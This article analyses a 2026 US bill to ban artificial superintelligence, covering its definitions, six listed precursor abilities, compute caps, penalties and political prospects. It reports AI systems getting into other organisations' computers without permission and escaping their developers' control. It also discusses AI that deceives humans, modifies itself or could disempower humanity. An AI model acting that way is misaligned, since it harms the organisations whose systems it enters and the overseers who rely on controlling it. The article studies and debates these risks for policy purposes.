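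Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. By then the sponsors' statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also used "exceeds". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard paraphrased the definition as AI that surpasses people "across most fields". A court would apply the statute's wording, not a summary's, but the differences between these versions show how much the definition depends on a few words.

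| Definition | Pocket calculator | Leading AI model of late 2026 | Weaker model that somebody could easily upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement: outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Summary of 3 September: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered, if the upgraded version would be |
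| Sponsors' description at introduction: exceeds people across most domains | Not covered | Borderline | Not covered until somebody upgrades it |

The calculator is an easy case. It beats everyone at arithmetic, but nobody would say it performs a broad range of tasks. Even if each of the millions of possible sums counts as a different task, they are all the same kind of task.

The leading model is much harder to classify. The word "match" would extend the ban to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person, while superintelligence is more capable than that. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the summary described a ban on a product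 OpenAI was already releasing. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" would exclude models that only equal people.

Whether a model exceeds people in "most" domains depends on how one counts domains, even though "most" means more than half and so looks more precise than "a broad range". Suppose a model exceeds people in 12 of 20 domains on some official list, or 60%. If the 12 include several branches of mathematics and programming, an equally sensible list might combine them into six. The same model would then exceed people in 6 of 14 domains, or 43%, and would be legal. Congress could avoid this by putting a list in the bill or telling an agency to write one, though developers would then have a strong interest in how the agency grouped the subjects.

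The phrase "human cognitive performance" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the performance of an average adult, a typical professional or the best specialist alive. An average adult cannot read an X-ray, so a model could read X-rays better than the average adult and still be worse than every radiologist. The October 2025 statement avoided the ambiguity by comparing AI with "all humans". A legislature could also avoid it by specifying a lower standard.

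The words about easy modification would prohibit a developer from stopping just short of superintelligence and leaving its customers to complete the last step. But "easily" has borderline cases. Many realistic changes would fall between one that takes a programmer a weekend, which is easy, and one that takes a hundred engineers a year, which is not. It may also be uncertain whether a change would work until somebody tries it. The sponsors' description at introduction does not mention easy modification, so a ban that followed it closely would be clearer but also easier to evade.

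### Systems that could disempower humanity

A system can also count as a superintelligence under the bill because of the damage it could do. The 3 September summary included AI capable of stripping humanity of power, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". When the sponsors introduced the bill, they referred to AI with sufficient capabilities "to destroy or disempower humanity" and no longer mentioned "undermining". Omitting that word was probably wise, because a chatbot that writes persuasive lies about an election arguably helps to undermine a government without threatening humanity.

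This clause fits the purpose of the ban better than a comparison with human intelligence does. It would cover a system that could design and spread a lethal virus but was worse than people at most other things. It would leave out a system that beat everyone at chess, translation and tax law but could do no serious damage.

It is still vague in places. If people continue to vote but their governments follow an AI system's advice on nearly everything, it is unclear whether humanity has lost power. The clause also leaves open whether a system must be able to act alone or could succeed with human help. Casar has warned about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which suggests that he would count both. On that reading, a fairly modest system might qualify if it supplied the last thing a well-armed general needed for a coup.

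The larger difficulty is empirical, because testers cannot let a system try to overthrow a government and would have to judge its ability from smaller tests, as Anthropic did with weapons. The danger would also depend on what people connected the system to, which its developer may not know in advance.

### The listed warning abilities

The bill would ban superintelligence and any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill. The bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for internal use.

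One of the six is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

Some of these descriptions, read literally, could cover ordinary software. A poker program deceives its opponents when it bluffs, and a spam filter that retrains itself each night arguably modifies its own functions. Sanders and Casar presumably don't want to ban either, and a judge might require the deception or modification to be of a kind that could lead to superintelligence. The judge would then have to decide what could lead to superintelligence, and researchers disagree deeply about that.

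Reason objected that the bill would outlaw AI that leading developers already have. When announcing the bill, the sponsors themselves said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cited METR's estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research. It accepted that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argued that "automate" needs no such judgement.

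The point about existing models seems right, but "automate" is vaguer than the article suggests, because the bill's phrase doesn't specify how much of AI research a system must take over. A program that tries 500 settings overnight automates one step, and engineers have used such programs for years. A system that chose the questions, ran the experiments and trained its own successor would automate nearly all of the process.

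Covering existing models may not be a mistake, either. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including the development of new AI by AI. Someone who thinks present models are already too dangerous will see covering them as the purpose of the list. In that case the bill's title is misleading, because a voter who supports banning a hypothetical superintelligence might not want to ban a tool she uses at work. Supporters would have to defend the wider ban by showing that preventing the harm is worth losing those tools.

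Requiring only one ability also makes the category much larger. Suppose each of six warning abilities occurs independently in 10% of otherwise harmless models. About 47% of those models would have at least one (1 − 0.9⁶), but only about 11% would have two or more. Abilities tend to occur together in practice, so the real gap would probably be smaller. The six abilities also don't all deserve the same treatment. The ability to help substantially with biological weapons is by itself a good reason to restrict a model, while the ability to deceive people may matter mainly in a system that can also act without supervision.

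### Applying a ban in time

Lawyers can reasonably object that a ban defined by an outcome may take effect too late for a court to enforce it, because nobody can show that a system exceeds people in most domains until somebody has built and tested it. The bill would have a new federal department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but that assumes people could still destroy one.

The objection is partly wrong, because the bill bans developing a superintelligence as well as deploying one. Criminal law often punishes attempts. A group that plans a bank robbery and drives to the bank with guns can be convicted even if it never takes any money. But prosecutors usually have to prove that the person intended to commit the crime. The October 2025 statement noted that many leading AI companies say openly that they aim to build superintelligence. Under such a ban, they would probably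 stop saying so and describe the same work as making better assistants.

The list of warning abilities is one solution to the timing problem, since the ban would apply before a system reached superintelligence. But if the abilities appear too early, the ban would stop a great deal of useful work, and if they appear too late, it would give little protection. Nobody knows how long the interval between any of these abilities and superintelligence would be, and better wording can't remove that empirical uncertainty.

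Another solution is to cap training compute, and the bill uses a compute threshold for its temporary pause. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of the new department would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not already released. After the pause, they would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Casar has stressed that the pause would not affect all AI.

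An official can apply this pause without defining superintelligence. It has the usual faults of a compute threshold, since it would cover a model like the original GPT-4 and miss one like DeepSeek-V3. Large departments nearly always have vacancies, so the "fully staffed" condition could extend the pause indefinitely, and an administration that disliked the safety rules could prolong it by hiring slowly. A ban on modifying covered systems could also stop a developer from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests, unless the law exempted safety work.

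A permanent cap would become less effective as training methods improved. Suppose, for illustration, that building a superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods and that the amount needed halves every year. A cap of 10²⁵ would then prevent it for about ten years, because halving a number ten times divides it by roughly 1,000. Each further tenfold reduction in the cap would add only about 3.3 years, while stopping many more harmless projects. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the cap or slow the improvement of training methods.

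In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. It would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, place many smaller projects under monitoring, and restrict research that could make advanced AI easier to build. Inspectors could enforce the computing limit without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence, which is a considerable advantage when governments don't trust each other. The limit on research would be much less clear, because a method that makes a hospital's diagnostic model cheaper to train may do the same for advanced AI.

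### A bill to study superintelligence first

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), handled the timing problem differently. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although Congress could later approve a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy. Its definition of superintelligence combines several features, including superhuman cognitive performance and the ability to work autonomously for long periods.

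A calculator doesn't meet the autonomy requirement, because it does nothing until somebody presses a key. The requirement also excludes a system that only answers questions, however good its answers are. Such a system may still be dangerous, because people could carry out its instructions themselves. They could also make it autonomous by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers.

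A loose definition is less of a problem in S. 2938 than in S. 5493, because S. 2938 would mainly set up a testing programme. Officials would help Congress assess whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control. They would also develop options for government oversight, including possible nationalisation, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise", according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. "Seems likely" is vague, but it allows officials to plan before anyone has built a superintelligence. If they made that judgment too early, taxpayers would have paid for an unnecessary report.

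However, if the testing programme found that a superintelligence was likely within months, Congress would still have to pass a law to stop anyone from building it. Supporters of S. 5493 could fairly reply that a study is of little use if Congress acts too slowly on its findings.

### Penalties and prior approval

Under S. 5493, individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

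The comparison with nuclear weapons makes sense in terms of possible harm, but an engineer training a model, unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, may not know what it can do until after training. Prosecutors would therefore find recklessness easier to prove than intent, and may need a recklessness charge to prosecute someone who carelessly trains an extremely dangerous system.

Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as when a hunter fires into a wood without checking whether anyone is there. The hunter lacks a fact he could have checked, but an engineer with a borderline superintelligence may know every relevant fact about it. Her only risk is then that a jury will later apply the word "superintelligence" differently than she does, and the demand for fair notice is strongest in such cases.

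Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, answers the complaint about the definition by arguing that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, a point it credits to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, "it may be too late to act".

This argument is a good defence of the bill's system of prior approval, because a department with technical advisers could examine each plan, interpret the unclear words and tell the developer what it may do. It is a weaker defence of prison sentences for people who guess wrongly what those words mean. Congress could combine the two by punishing anyone who trains a covered system without approval or ignores the department's decision. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the developer lacked permission,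 and the jury would not have to decide what superintelligence means.

### When "super intelligence" means all AI

President Trump has made the terminology more confusing. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that US government documents would replace "artificial" with "super" because "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". He added that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

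A week later, The White House (2026) published Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as AI. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to produce a definition. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

Under the new usage, spam filters and chess programs count as super intelligence. One objection is that a word covering every system is too broad to identify the ones that need special precautions. A government that calls all AI "super intelligence" needs another term for AI that exceeds people in most domains.

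This is a problem of ambiguity, so people can resolve it by stating which meaning they intend. It need not affect S. 5493 directly, because the bill defines "artificial superintelligence" for its own purposes and an executive order cannot rewrite a definition that Congress has enacted.

The order could do more damage in public debate and diplomacy. Roll Call reported that Trump told the same audience that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A listener could take this as a plan to build machines that surpass humanity, or as a plan to lead in AI generally. A company that advertised its work on "super intelligence" could also claim to be only following official usage, which would make it harder to prove that the company intended to build a system the bill would ban. Negotiators with other countries would do better to describe the systems they are worried about without using the name.

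### The case for and against the ban

The bill's sponsors cite recent incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers without permission. They also accuse the companies of breaking promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Cappelletti.

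These incidents are good evidence that developers sometimes fail to control existing systems, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because somebody could fix the faults that let those systems escape. Supporters of a ban can still argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that a mistake might be permanent. That argument does not require proof that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

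Reason magazine complained that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a weak objection by itself, because all precaution works that way, including the approval of new medicines. Critics have a better case when they argue that the listed abilities are too broad and the penalties too severe. Even some people who worry about superintelligence have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

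Others fear that a ban in one country would let its rivals go ahead. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, and Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. The comparison gives some reason to hope that hostile governments can reach a deal, but less reason to hope that they can define what it covers, because inspectors could count missiles but have no similar way to count superintelligences. An international deal would probably have to use a proxy such as training compute.

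### The bill after the November elections

In September the bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona who helped introduce the House bill, wants her party to put a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day.

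Both versions of the bill were still in committee. A later petition, Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, points out that the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers, including many Republican votes. His administration has already ruled out mandatory licences for new models.

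Voters also approved about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, according to Landes. But they were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure, so these results are poor evidence of support for banning superintelligence.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower alternative, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support. This bill would not have to specify what counts as most domains or which people to compare AI with. But Reason found that the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

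A legal definition of recursive self-improvement could easily be too narrow or too broad. At a press call in September, Casar described it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If a law applied only when there was no human input at all, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve one decision a month. A law covering any AI system that speeds up AI research would include ordinary programming assistants.

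Legislators could regulate particular actions instead. For example, they could forbid an AI system from starting a large training run, or changing its successor's training, unless a named employee has reviewed and approved the plan. Inspectors could check the records without deciding whether the company was engaged in recursive self-improvement. "Reviewed" would have borderline cases too, such as when an employee approves 400 plans in an afternoon and has little time to read each one. But a regulator could set a minimum time for each review, or ask the employee to explain some of the plans she had approved.
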